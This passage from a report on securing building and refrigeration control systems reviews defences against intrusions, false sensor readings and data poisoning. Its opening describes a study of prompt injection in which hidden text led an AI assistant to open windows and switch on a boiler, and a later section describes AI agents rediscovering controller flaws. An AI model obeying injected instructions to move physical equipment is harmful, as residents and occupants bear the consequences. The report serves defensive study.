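The study covered 14 attacks, most of them on data and accounts rather than on the home. Nassi and colleagues reported that 73% of the threats were high risk or worse, but the ratings they list give ten out of 14, or 71%. They rated four attacks critical, including opening the windows, because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the resident. They rated the attacks on the boiler and the lights high. The ratings rest on the researchers' own judgement of harm and likelihood, and the films of the devices moving are stronger evidence than the percentages.

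Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and waited while the company worked on them. Google's response, printed in the paper, describes several changes:

- The assistant asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices.
- A classifier screens incoming content for malicious instructions.
- The handling of suspicious web links is stricter.

Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations, and that its defences held. It also called the scenarios theoretical, although one attack had switched on a real boiler. Nassi and colleagues estimated that good defences would reduce the risk to between very low and medium, assuming that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. They did not test this estimate by attacking the repaired product.

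Requiring confirmation is probably the change that matters most for buildings, because a person must then approve an action before text can cause the controller to move a valve. It works less well the more often people are asked to confirm. A homeowner who sees one request a week will read it, but an operator who approves 60 set-point changes a day may soon approve them all without reading them, just as people learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false.

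Published tests since then have not involved commercial buildings. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes tests of injected instructions on simulated robots. The tests measured separately whether the language model accepted the instructions and whether the robot carried them out. Measuring both would be useful for buildings too, because a model may accept a bad instruction that the equipment then rejects.

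The facilities manager's assistant in the office block reads complaints from tenants, reports from contractors and perhaps manuals from the web, so strangers can write text that it will read. If it can change set points as well as answer questions, the situation resembles the one in the flat, except that hundreds of people work in the building.

Prompt injection may be easier to contain in building assistants than in general-purpose ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that existing defences reduce the risk of prompt injection without solving it, and that fixed limits on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible. An assistant that runs the heating needs much less flexibility than one that writes emails and browses the web, because it needs only a short list of commands. Room set points between 18 °C and 24 °C cover most of an ordinary day. Injected text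 that makes the model request 35 °C has no effect if the controller below it rejects the command.

### The easier way in

Each attack on the learned part of a system needs special access, such as the ability to alter many readings, months of influence over training data, or a way to put text in front of an assistant. An intruder who can reach the settings page needs none of these and can change the set point, as the refrigeration attackers did, or loosen the limits on the learned controller. The live cooling system kept its sensor list, permitted actions and limits together in one configuration for each site. Anyone who can edit that configuration has more power over the plant than someone who fools the model, and the plant's engineers will often have good reasons to edit it.

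Of the five differences, only hidden text has a demonstrated attack on a working product, and that was in a flat. The live cooling experiments show that a learned controller can cope with a steady sensor error, that its commands are harder to predict, and that it can hand control back to written rules, but nobody was attacking it. The evidence that false readings harm a learned controller, and that the fault-tolerant design works, comes from simulated buildings. The evidence for poisoning consists of theorems and numerical examples. So far there are only arguments that an intruder could hide behind a learned controller's unusual commands, or reach many buildings through the company that supplies the model, though attackers have already reached cameras and cold rooms through suppliers.

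## Defences for networks and devices

The refrigeration attackers and the thieves at Target used existing connections and logins, without fooling any sensor or model. The defences against such intrusions are old and mostly well understood. Applying them across thousands of buildings is much harder, as most have a facilities manager but nobody who works on security.

Four tests help to judge whether a measure will work at that scale:

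- Cost per building. A chain with 500 shops pays for every router and every technician's visit 500 times.
- Expert tuning on site. NIST's *Cybersecurity for Building Systems*, a project description from February 2026, points out that most people in building services have no expertise in cybersecurity. If a measure needs a specialist in every plant room, most buildings will go without it.
- Old equipment. Controllers often last 10 to 15 years, so a measure has to protect the devices already on the wall.
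- Changes of contractor. If only the last contractor understood how a measure worked, the building loses it when that firm leaves.

The ratings below are rough judgements from how each measure works, since few costs per building seem to be public.

| Measure | Cost per building | Expert tuning on site | Works on old equipment | Survives a change of contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the public internet | Low | Little | Yes | Only if someone keeps checking |
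| Controlled vendor access | Low when shared by many buildings | Little after set-up | Yes | Yes, if the owner holds the accounts |
| Unique passwords and multi-factor login | Low | Little | Passwords mostly, multi-factor login rarely | Only if the owner holds them |
| Segmentation | Moderate to high | Much | Yes | Often erodes |
| Authenticated protocols | High in an existing building | Much | Rarely | Only if the owner holds the keys |
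| Patching | Moderate, and it recurs | Some | Not after support ends | Depends on the contract |
| Asset inventory | Low | Some | Yes | Yes, if someone updates it |
| Offline backups | Low | Little | Mostly | Yes, if the owner has a copy |
| Manual operation | Low | Little | Yes | Yes, if the owner's staff practise it |

### What the US agencies advise

On 5 November 2026, three days after the second wave of refrigeration attacks, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the federal departments of health, agriculture and transportation published a joint fact sheet on protecting refrigeration and cold storage. According to CBS News' *Federal agencies warn organizations about potential cyberattacks on industrial refrigerators*, it encouraged grocery stores, healthcare facilities and others to tighten their security.

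The news site ISSSource lists eight actions that the agencies wanted owners to take immediately: end public internet exposure, isolate control devices, secure their logins, apply patches, restrict access, keep reliable backups, monitor and report, and review the ranges of their set points (gHale (2026), in *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*). The first seven concern networks and devices, while the last limits what the equipment will do no matter who gives the command.

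*US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that the fact sheet names no manufacturer, flaw or attacker, so a shop owner can't tell from it whether a particular controller is at risk. The French government's alert of 12 October did name two Danfoss product lines, but it didn't help shops with Dixell controllers. General advice is less specific, but it also applies to brands that nobody has attacked yet.

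In August, two months before the French attack, NIST published a quick-start infographic for people who run building automation with limited resources. Michael Galler, one of the two engineers who announced it, had described precautions for small heating and ventilation networks five years earlier in *Basic Recommendations For HVAC Cybersecurity* (Galler, 2021). He argued that anyone could easily apply some of them to any system.

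Some building owners still don't follow basic security advice. In *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025), the consultancy Kroll reports finding default passwords, loosely controlled vendor access, missing backups, and devices past the end of their support when it assessed building systems. Kroll doesn't say how many systems had each problem, and its clients may differ from the average owner, although companies that pay for an assessment are probably more careful than most.

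NIST's current project may help more with the shortage of experts. NIST plans to produce ready-made security profiles for different types of building, so a school's owner could start from the one for schools instead of hiring someone to design a profile. It expects this to take several years.

### Taking controllers off the internet

A controller is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach its login page. Maintenance staff and contractors often set it up that way on purpose so they can troubleshoot remotely, according to Claroty's *How to Find and Secure Internet-Exposed Cooling Controllers Across Multi-Site Facilities* (2026). The owner can close that route and have anyone who still needs remote access connect through a virtual private network, a private mobile network, or a firewall that accepts connections only from listed addresses. This doesn't change the controller itself, so it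 works even on a 15-year-old device.

This would probably have prevented most of the damage in France, but it might not have helped the French blood service, where the attackers got in through a supplier.

A suitable router costs little compared with the loss an attack could cause. Claroty puts the immediate loss at €50,000 to €270,000 per site, and the reported total for France suggests that most shops were nearer the lower figure. Suppose the router and a technician's visit cost €500. That is 1% of €50,000, so the money is well spent if the chance of such an attack during the router's life is above 1%. Attackers hit about 7% of France's supermarkets in one night.

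Stores still have reasons to keep remote access. A refrigeration contractor may look after hundreds of shops with a handful of technicians, and its contract may promise a response time that it can meet only by checking freezers remotely. Midnight Blue's *Don't bother patching*, a November 2026 article from a Dutch security firm, explains that chains sometimes risk breaching a maintenance contract or insurance policy if they cut remote maintenance, and that moving everyone to a private network is not trivial. A shop that unplugs its controller could be uninsured for an ordinary compressor failure, which is far more common than a cyberattack.

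CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026) tells operators to disconnect the controllers or filter access to them. Where remote administration is essential, it says that limiting access to trusted addresses can serve as a temporary first step. This keeps the contractor connected while blocking other addresses. But the list needs updating whenever the contractor changes, and a technician who is locked out when no one is available to update it may be tempted to open the controller to everyone again.

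The evidence of adoption is better for this measure than for any other. Data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, show that the number of exposed controllers in the two affected product families had fallen by 53% by 5 November (Coker, 2026, *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*). Censys thought the drop was consistent with owners disconnecting devices or providers acting for them.

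Five days later, Midnight Blue still found hundreds of Danfoss systems and more than 1,000 from Copeland and its Dixell brand on the public internet. Some of the Danfoss systems were probably decoys that researchers had set up to watch attackers. Midnight Blue also found hundreds of controllers from Eliwell, a similar maker whose products the attackers had not targeted.

### Vendor access and passwords

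Kroll recommends controlled vendor access, which replaces contractors' separate and often shared logins with a single gateway run by the owner. Each technician has a named account and can reach only the equipment their firm maintains, and the gateway records each session. An owner of 500 shops can set this up once and, when a contractor leaves, close its accounts centrally.

At Target, such an entrance could have asked for a second proof of identity before accepting the stolen password, and limited a contractor with a billing account to the billing pages. It would do less against an intruder who controls the contractor's own computers, because that intruder uses an approved account. The shared entrance also becomes a target, as Verkada's support server did, so the owner has to protect it better than any single building could protect its own entrance.

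Unique passwords stop an intruder who tries the factory password or one learned at another shop. It is unclear how much they would have helped in the refrigeration attacks. On 28 October, Claroty's *Managing KNX Risks in Retail BMS* (2026) still described the attackers' way into the French stores' systems as unknown. A week later, the company's guide to exposed controllers attributed such attacks to equipment protected only by factory-default credentials. Some Danfoss software also had a known flaw that let an intruder log in without the shop's password.

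A password might have made more difference in the German office building. If the installer had set one and given it to the owner, the intruders would have had to get past it before locking the owner out.

The software on most old controllers does not support multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password. The owner can instead require it at the shared network entry point, which protects the old devices behind it as long as there is no other way in.

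### Dividing the network

Network segmentation divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. A switch or firewall sorts the traffic into separate zones and passes only what the rules allow. In the office block, the heating controllers might exchange messages with the BMS server, and the server might send energy figures to the accounts department, but a laptop in accounts could not reach a valve. Kroll also recommends separate zones for heating, doors, lighting and lifts, and a buffer zone between the office and building networks for services that both use.

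Segmentation would have made it much harder for the thieves to move through Target's network. It could also have kept an intruder in a French freezer's controller from reaching the tills, though it would not have protected the freezer itself, whose login page was open to the internet.

The main difficulty in dividing a network is working out the rules for what can cross each boundary. Somebody has to know which devices need to communicate, and in an old building there may be no record. BACnet devices, for example, find each other by broadcasting across their network, and these broadcasts normally stop at a boundary unless an engineer configures a way across. If the engineer misses a needed connection, the boiler may stop receiving requests for heat. The next contractor may get round the problem by plugging a mobile modem into the controller, which reconnects it to the outside. A small owner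 can probably maintain only one boundary, between the building systems and everything else. A chain with identical shops can design that boundary once and copy it.

Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, a report on cyber-physical systems, analysed more than 750,000 devices in some of the biggest data centres. Only one of 3,695 heating and cooling devices was directly on the internet, but a third of them, and 14% of building management systems, were "one hop" away, meaning next to a system with a risky internet connection. An intruder would still have to take over that neighbouring system to reach them, and Claroty, which sells tools for finding such paths, did not count break-ins. The owners of these data centres, who have money and staff, had largely finished taking equipment off the internet but had not finished dividing their networks.

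### Protocols that check the sender

BACnet Secure Connect, which ASHRAE added to the BACnet standard in 2019, encrypts messages with the same technology as secure websites. Each device holds a digital certificate, and other devices reject connections from any device whose certificate they cannot verify. KNX Secure protects KNX messages in a similar way, using secret keys. Either would stop a stranger's laptop from sending a new set point over the cable, and KNX Secure would have prevented the laboratory attack in which researchers altered temperature readings in transit. They would not have stopped the refrigeration attackers if, as seems likely, those attackers came in through the controllers' management pages.

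According to Claroty, KNX Secure dates from 2015 and is an optional extension that existing installations lack unless someone adds it. Most old devices have to be replaced to support it. Owners of old BACnet devices can instead put a secure gateway in front of a group of them, but messages behind the gateway remain unprotected.

Keys and certificates also need managing. Certificates expire, and the installer typically keeps the KNX keys in the building's project file. If the installer goes out of business and the owner never received that file, the next contractor may have to reset every device.

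Claroty's data-centre study, which Claroty (2026) announced on 29 July, found that 88% of 66,395 building management systems communicated over insecure protocols. Claroty explicitly describes only BACnet, which 42% of the systems used, as lacking encryption and authentication. The often-repeated claim that nearly 90% of data-centre building systems use protocols without encryption or authentication is therefore a little stronger than the source, though the difference is small if the other protocols are like the old versions of KNX.

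The figure shows what is in use and gives little indication of how many owners have tried the secure versions. But data centres have more security staff than ordinary offices, so offices are unlikely to be ahead in adopting these versions.

### Whether to patch first

Patching means installing a manufacturer's corrected software. In 2025, Claroty researchers reported three flaws in a Danfoss refrigeration controller, and Danfoss' *Post-Authentication Vulnerabilities* (2025) told customers to install version 4.3.1. After the French attack, Danfoss repeated this advice in a statement to Cooling Post and said customers should run the latest software.

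In November 2026, Midnight Blue argued that owners should not spend scarce time on this. Its researcher Carlo Meijer had examined version 5.3.2, then the newest, and found six new flaws in under an hour, by hand and without AI. The flaws could let a stranger take over the controller without logging in. Midnight Blue withheld the details while it worked with Danfoss, and told owners to take the controllers off the internet first.

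Events since then have mostly supported Midnight Blue. On 14 November, EconoTimes' *Germany Warns Operators to Secure Vulnerable Danfoss Refrigeration Controls* (2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency considered version 5.4.0 unaffected. Eleven days later, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Unauthenticated flaw in Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA controllers allows remote code execution* (2026) summarised an advisory from CISA that listed 5.4.0 as affected and put the fix in a later version. On 2 December, Danfoss was still working on it, according to gHale (2026), in *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix*. An owner who rushed to install 5.4.0 in mid-November would have believed for more than a week that the controller was safe. (CISA's advisory covers one flaw, so the update may have fixed some of the others.)

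Danfoss has a better case for patching than the title *Don't bother patching* suggests. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* reports that the company also recommends keeping administrative access on trusted networks or behind a virtual private network. CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*, the advisory on the 2025 flaws, likewise recommended minimising exposure. Midnight Blue itself notes that strangers published working attack code for the older flaws within 48 hours of the French attack. After that, people with hardly any skill could attack an exposed, unpatched controller. Patches also matter behind a private network, since a contractor's infected laptop can reach the controller there.

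They differ on how many flaws are left. If a controller has nine flaws and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5^9, or 99.8%. After a patch that fixes three, it is still 98.4%. If the controller only ever had three, the same patch brings the chance to zero. Six new flaws in an hour suggest that this product is much closer to the nine-flaw case. Removing the controller from the internet helps in both cases because fewer people can try to attack it.

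For an owner with one free afternoon, disconnecting the device comes first. The update can wait until the next service visit but should not be skipped. For controllers that may already have been attacked, CERT-FR similarly advises operators to limit access to the contractors and reset the device to its factory state before applying the patches.

Many owners never get as far as choosing a defence. In Claroty's data-centre study, 40% of building management systems ran outdated software. Security Magazine's *75% of Organizations’ Building Systems Affected by Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports another Claroty study, in which three quarters of organisations had building systems with flaws that attackers were known to have used. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because if 1% of devices have such a flaw, which is about the share in the data centres, an organisation with 140 devices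 has a 75% chance of owning at least one.

### When AI looks for the flaws

Logan (2026), in *The Pain in the Cold Chain*, describes a test by his employer, Finite State, which sells software for analysing the programs inside devices. The company gave a group of AI agents an old version of the Danfoss controller's software, without the published descriptions of its three known flaws. The agents found two of the flaws within hours. They missed the least serious one, a kind they had not been set up to look for.

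An engineer prepared the run and reviewed the results. Finite State confirmed one of the two flaws by running it in a laboratory and the other only by analysis, and it did not carry out a complete attack. It does not claim that AI played any part in France. The flaws had also been public since 2025, so the models' training data might have included descriptions of them, which would make the test less blind.

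Claroty had an AI agent reproduce already published flaws in under 30 minutes for six dollars. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but their results are easy to believe, since a human expert needed only an hour to find six new flaws in the same product line. The need for expertise never did much to protect a controller this weak, but now people without that expertise can look for flaws too, and cheaply enough to check hundreds of obscure products that no researcher has examined. Manufacturers could run the same kind of test for about the same price before releasing their software.

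Repairs have not sped up in the same way. Logan cites figures from other industries, mostly office IT, in which attackers begin using a published flaw after a median of five days, while organisations take about 137 days on average to patch a critical one. He says refrigeration is slower still because operators can't casually restart a system that keeps food cold, some devices can only be replaced, and many operators don't know which version runs where. Danfoss had fixed its known flaws more than a year before the French attack, but the attackers reportedly targeted older versions. AI therefore strengthens the argument for disconnecting controllers first, because owners have longer to patch a controller that strangers can't reach.

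### Inventories, backups and manual operation

An asset inventory lists every device, with its location, model, software version, network connections and maintenance firm. It does not stop attacks by itself, but when CERT-FR warned about two product lines on 12 October, only owners who knew which devices they had could act. Claroty thinks missing records are the main reason cooling controllers stay exposed, because outside contractors install them and the IT department never learns of them.

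Claroty offers a free program that lists the devices on a building's network, and a contractor can also make a useful list by hand. The list helps most when the building changes contractors, especially if the contract requires the old firm to hand over its passwords, project files and keys with it.

A backup for these systems is a copy of the set points, schedules and control programs, stored where an intruder on the network can't reach it. The French shops would need one because CERT-FR's steps for a compromised controller include wiping it and setting it up again from scratch. That takes one visit with a backup, but without one somebody has to work out the right temperature and defrost schedule for every cabinet. The owner of the German office building would also have recovered faster with a copy of the device settings. Backups have to be tested, as the US fact sheet recommends, though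 busy owners presumably skip this step.

People can run the equipment without the BMS if it has manual controls, such as a hand-operated valve, a local switch on the chiller or, as in the German building, the circuit breakers. Old plant is often easier to run this way because it still has the switches. The French blood service recovered partly by shutting down cold rooms manually, while the supermarket staff in southern Sweden had no comparable option.

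This defence also covers attacks on the supplier. Kroll mentions the 2023 ransomware attack on Johnson Controls, a large maker of building systems, which also affected its customers. The defence only works if somebody is in the building and knows which switch to use, and a supermarket may have no one there at three in the morning.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws make parts of this list mandatory. Member states had to apply NIS2, a directive adopted in 2022, from 18 October 2024, though many passed their national laws late. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals, energy companies, data centres, and food producers and wholesalers. These organisations must manage their risks with measures such as backups, asset management, access control, checks on suppliers and, where appropriate, multi-factor login. After a significant incident,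 they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month.

The directive does not cover many of the buildings in this report. Food retail is not on its list, so a supermarket chain is covered only through its other business, such as wholesaling, or if national law goes further. A village butcher or the owner of an ordinary office block will usually be exempt.

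The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers instead, so it affects those buildings indirectly. Since 11 September 2026, a month before the French attack, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. Logan does not judge whether any manufacturer complied in October.

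The act's main requirements start in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The period has to reflect how long customers can expect to use the product, so a controller that normally lasts 15 years should get more than five years of support. The duty to report covers products already on the market, but the design and support duties generally apply to them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. A shop that bought its refrigeration controller in 2020 could still be using it in 2035 with no right to a patch under the act.

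## Checking readings and limiting commands

Owners cannot keep out every intruder. The French blood service could not secure its supplier's system, and few owners can stop a visitor from warming a thermostat in a lobby. Once an intruder gets in, it helps to have a measurement the intruder has not tampered with, or equipment that cannot carry out the most harmful commands.

### A thermometer on its own line

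The simplest measure is an independent second sensor, with its own power and connection, that alerts a person. A separate system like this warned the blood service in November. A village butcher could get much the same protection from a battery-powered thermometer that sends a text message when the freezer gets warmer than −15 °C. An intruder who gained access to the thermometer could silence it but could not use it to warm the meat, because it doesn't control anything.

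Adding more sensors to the same controller helps much less, because an attacker who takes over the controller also controls every sensor connected to it. Even separate sensors of the same kind can fail together, as they did in the radio interference tests. A cheap glass thermometer that someone checks every morning would have stayed accurate.

An energy meter can also serve as a check. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a learned cooling controller for hotels. One of their design rules is to verify the controller's effect with an instrument that the system cannot alter. For one hotel, they fitted a formula that predicts daily energy use, mostly from heat and humidity. Over a 46-day test period, the predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered total.

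Estimates for single days were much less accurate, with typical errors of 9% to 13%. A falsification that added 3% to the bill, as in the BIoTA calculation, would be too small to detect among errors of that size. By Ali and colleagues' arithmetic, it takes about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size, and about four months for a 5% saving. Unexplained waste should take about as long to establish. The hotel also used 26% more energy for the same peak heat and humidity in one December than in the previous one, and nothing on the bill would distinguish a change like that from an attack. The meter can therefore reveal a long and expensive falsification, but it can't help with a server room that overheats in one night.

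Owners can also record the traffic between their controllers and the server. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a recording of more than 200 gigabytes from over 100 controllers at a working water facility in the United States. A separate recording can show that the operators' screens differ from what the controllers reported. The message-timing detector for KNX cables would also need one. But if a sensor is wrong, the recording contains the same wrong reading.

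### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value that a model of the building predicts. If the model predicts 21.0 °C in the meeting room and the thermostat reads 20.6 °C, the residual is −0.4 °C. Some error is normal, so the software needs a test for when the residual is too large.

The simple test raises an alarm whenever the size of one residual exceeds a threshold. The cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, keeps a running score instead:

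new score = max(0, old score + size of the residual − allowance)

The score starts at zero. The allowance is a little larger than the average error in normal operation, so the score falls back towards zero when nothing is wrong. When the score passes its own threshold, the software raises an alarm and resets the score to zero.

Suppose the meeting room's residual is normally about 0.2 °C in size. The installer sets the simple threshold at 1 °C, the allowance at 0.3 °C and the threshold for the score at 2. If the thermostat starts to read 5 °C too low, both tests raise an alarm at the first reading. If it reads only 0.5 °C too low, the simple test never raises an alarm. The score grows by 0.2 with each reading and passes 2 at the eleventh, after 55 minutes if readings come every five minutes.

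Both tests need a prediction, and its quality depends on the data behind it. The easiest model to build uses only the sensor's own past readings, so it depends on the device it is meant to check. A better model also uses the commands sent to the equipment. In Urbina and colleagues' simulation of a power grid, models with commands limited the damage from undetected attacks about ten times better than models without them. For a building, the weather matters too. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) presents a model that predicts correct behaviour from the weather and the heating system's commands. The model was tested on 500 simulated faults of each type and 500 normal cases, and did better than the other fault detectors the paper reviewed. It can detect only faults that change how the building behaves.

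Setting the score's allowance and threshold requires a history of normal operation. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) sets both from past residuals and describes the cumulative sum as more sensitive than single-reading tests to small, lasting deviations. The history of normal operation has to be free of attacks and broken sensors, which is hard to guarantee in a building that nobody has checked for years.

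A third way to predict what a faulty sensor should read is to use the healthy sensors near it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that this requires spare sensors. Small buildings may not have any, because a thermostat needs only one sensor per zone.

Many air handlers already have a crude version of such checks, using rules that need no model. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (Tian, Sun and Qiao, 2023) describes a widely used set of 28 rules, 20 of which can identify sensor errors. One of them flags air that leaves the cooling coil warmer than it entered, which should be impossible. The rules tolerate ordinary inaccuracy. In the paper's simulation, small false temperatures seriously disturbed the building's power use without triggering any of the relevant rules. The rules are still worth having for broken sensors, which are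 far more common than attacks.

### 288 false alarms a day

Suppose a building has 1,000 sensors, each read every five minutes, and the test wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings. The test checks 288,000 readings a day and raises 288 false alarms, or one every five minutes on average. If each takes two minutes to check, someone spends more than nine and a half hours a day on them. Reducing this to one false alarm a day would require an error rate of one in 288,000.

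Urbina and colleagues argue for reporting the expected time between false alarms instead of a percentage, because a person can judge that time without knowing how many decisions the software makes.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer sensors. An owner who checks only the ten most important, such as those in the server room and the cold store, gets about three false alarms a day at the same rate per sensor. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it misses smaller errors.

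False alarms also add up with learned detectors. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection* (2025) reports 98.8% accuracy for a detector designed for heating and ventilation systems. Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so the false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 1.2%. If it were 1.2%, a detector giving one verdict every five minutes would raise about 3.5 false alarms a day in each building, or about 1,700 a day across a chain of 500 shops.

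### How far an undetected falsification can go

Researchers usually score a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier work on these detectors and found no common way of comparing them. They assumed the worst case, an attacker who knows everything about the detector and is never caught. Every detector then catches no attacks, so they measured how much harm the attacker could do while undetected. A detector can be useful even if it never raises an alarm, because the attacker has to keep false readings close to plausible ones to avoid setting it off.

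Researchers compared the two tests on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. In one stage, a controller stops the flow into a tank when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. When the researchers falsified the level readings, the simple test could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so tight that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented an overflow with a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

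Urbina and colleagues call this false-alarm rate tolerable, but it comes to more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank, and a facilities manager would not accept that many from a single room. The estimate is also rough, because it rests on eight hours of normal operation, enough time for about three false alarms.

In the stage of the plant that controls the water's acidity, even the best model couldn't keep the acidity within safe limits indefinitely. The water took more than five minutes to become dangerously acidic, compared with less than three under a simpler model. The extra time helps only if someone responds before it runs out. Rooms warm up much more slowly than this tank turned acidic, so the same kind of check should give building staff longer to respond, though the study did not include a building.

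Checking related sensors together reduced the possible harm further. The recordings from the water facility contained thousands of pairs of signals that moved together. A model that used a closely related signal allowed less undetected deviation than one that used each signal alone, as long as the attacker had falsified only one of the two. In an office, such a pair might be the temperature of a room and the temperature of the air blown into it.

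In the simulated power grid, a controller with the integral term from the first section corrected the effect of altered commands by itself, but it did not protect against false sensor readings.

If an intruder controls every reading and command that the check uses, the residual can stay at zero while the equipment behaves differently from what the readings show. Xiao and Weng (2026) found in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that false data in power grids can escape residual tests when it remains physically consistent, and they call for other defences alongside these tests. In a building, the obvious additional defence is a thermometer that is not connected to the BMS.

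### Control that allows for false readings

An alarm doesn't determine what the equipment should do until someone arrives, and Urbina and colleagues consider this one of the biggest unsolved problems. One answer is resilient control, in which the controller keeps running in a way that limits the harm from readings that may be false.

Tian and colleagues designed such a controller for buildings that sell flexibility to the power grid. The grid operator sends the building a power-use target every five minutes, and the controller adjusts the fans every 30 seconds to follow it while keeping the rooms comfortable. A building that follows the target badly can lose its place in the market. The ordinary controller plans ahead using a model of the building and assumes the temperature readings are correct.

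The resilient version considers a range of possible readings around the reported ones and chooses the fan speed with the smallest expected error in the worst case. Suppose that one fan speed misses the target by 1 kW if the readings are right and by 10 kW if they are false, while another misses by 2 kW if they are right and by 3 kW if they are false. The ordinary controller picks the first speed, and the resilient one picks the second.

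The test was a simulation of one building with one chiller, over one day of Orlando weather. The table gives the typical gap between actual and target power:

| Controller | Readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | 0.9 kW |
| Ordinary | False | 9.8 kW |
| Resilient | False | 2.6 kW |

A more detailed simulation gave almost the same improvement, from 9.2 kW to 2.7 kW. The room stayed near its set point of 24 °C under both controllers, so the occupants would probably have noticed nothing. The damage was to the building's power use, which would matter to a grid operator mainly if it happened in many buildings at once.

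The improvement depended on the false readings staying within the range the controller allowed for. Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested the 2023 method on the same model building with false readings that had no maximum size. The ordinary controller's error was 15.3 kW and the 2023 method's was 11.7 kW, a reduction of 23% instead of more than 70%. Their own method, which ignores readings too far from the expected value and follows a stored plan until believable readings return, reduced the error to 8.8 kW.

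A stored plan eventually runs out, so its length matters. Xiao and colleagues calculate that length by assuming that each reading has the same fixed chance of being false, independently of the others. This assumption fits a bad connection better than an attack, in which false readings could continue all night.

### Training against an adversary

Developers can also train a learned controller on false data before it is installed. In adversarial training, an opponent changes the controller's readings or commands to make it perform badly, and the controller learns to work despite the changes. The fault-tolerant heating controller described earlier faced random errors rather than an opponent.

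Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, tried this on a simple simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. The opponent altered the engine commands within a fixed limit. The equivalent in a building would be a controller commanding a valve to open to 40% and the valve opening to 50%. On the researchers' scale, landings with the engines off score 2.5 to 3, landings with the engines still running score 1 to 2.5, and anything below 1 means the spacecraft crashed or flew off the screen.

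| Version of the opponent | Training | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| A | Adversarial | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| B | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| B | Adversarial | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The training worked against both versions of the opponent, which differed in how they spread their attack budget over the engines. However, the controller trained against version B scored lower when nobody was attacking. An owner would have to accept that lower performance every day in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. The study did not test false sensor readings.

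In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a central wind farm controller against an opponent that falsified its measurements, with each side repeatedly learning to beat the other. The training changed the controller's worst-case result from a 39% loss of power, relative to a standard way of running the farm, to a 7.9% gain. A wind farm resembles a large cooling plant in that one controller coordinates many machines, but nobody has shown the same gain in an occupied building.

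The main weakness of adversarial training is that someone has to choose the opponent's strength in advance. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), for example, sets a fixed limit on how far its opponent may shift the readings in an electricity network. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an opponent of fixed strength tends to be either too destructive for the controller to learn or too weak to teach it anything useful. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) describes training against known opponents as a sufficient defence against known attacks, but that claim doesn't cover attacks nobody has thought of.

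Earlier tests may have overstated how well some controllers resist attack. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested each method in each simulated task against 2,328 trained attackers with different settings, where earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The results of such attacks depend heavily on their settings, so a controller may have withstood 30 attackers only because their settings were poor.

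Adversarial training also gives no protection against an intruder who changes the set point, and little against data poisoning. A controller that retrains every day, like the one in the Trane experiments, could gradually lose what it learned from this training unless the vendor repeats it.

Ali and colleagues deal with poisoning in another way, by limiting how much a single reading can change their temperature forecaster. The forecaster makes one small update every five minutes, and software caps the size of that update however wrong the reading is. After each of three sudden errors of 3 °C to 5 °C in the hotel's records, the forecasts settled again within 45 minutes. Each error lasted for only one reading, so this result doesn't show how the forecaster would handle weeks of plausible false data.

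### Limits on commands

All the measures so far depend on working out what is true. A safety envelope instead sets hard limits on commands, which a separate mechanism enforces whatever the controller sends. The equipment carries out commands within the limits, and the mechanism rejects any others or replaces them with the nearest permitted value.

The limit applies to a command regardless of its source. An intruder may have edited a schedule, a neural network may have received false temperatures, or a language model may have followed instructions hidden in an email. In each case the mechanism receives a number and compares it with the same two limits. An envelope therefore provides equal protection for rule-based and learned controllers, and the owner can keep it when switching between them.

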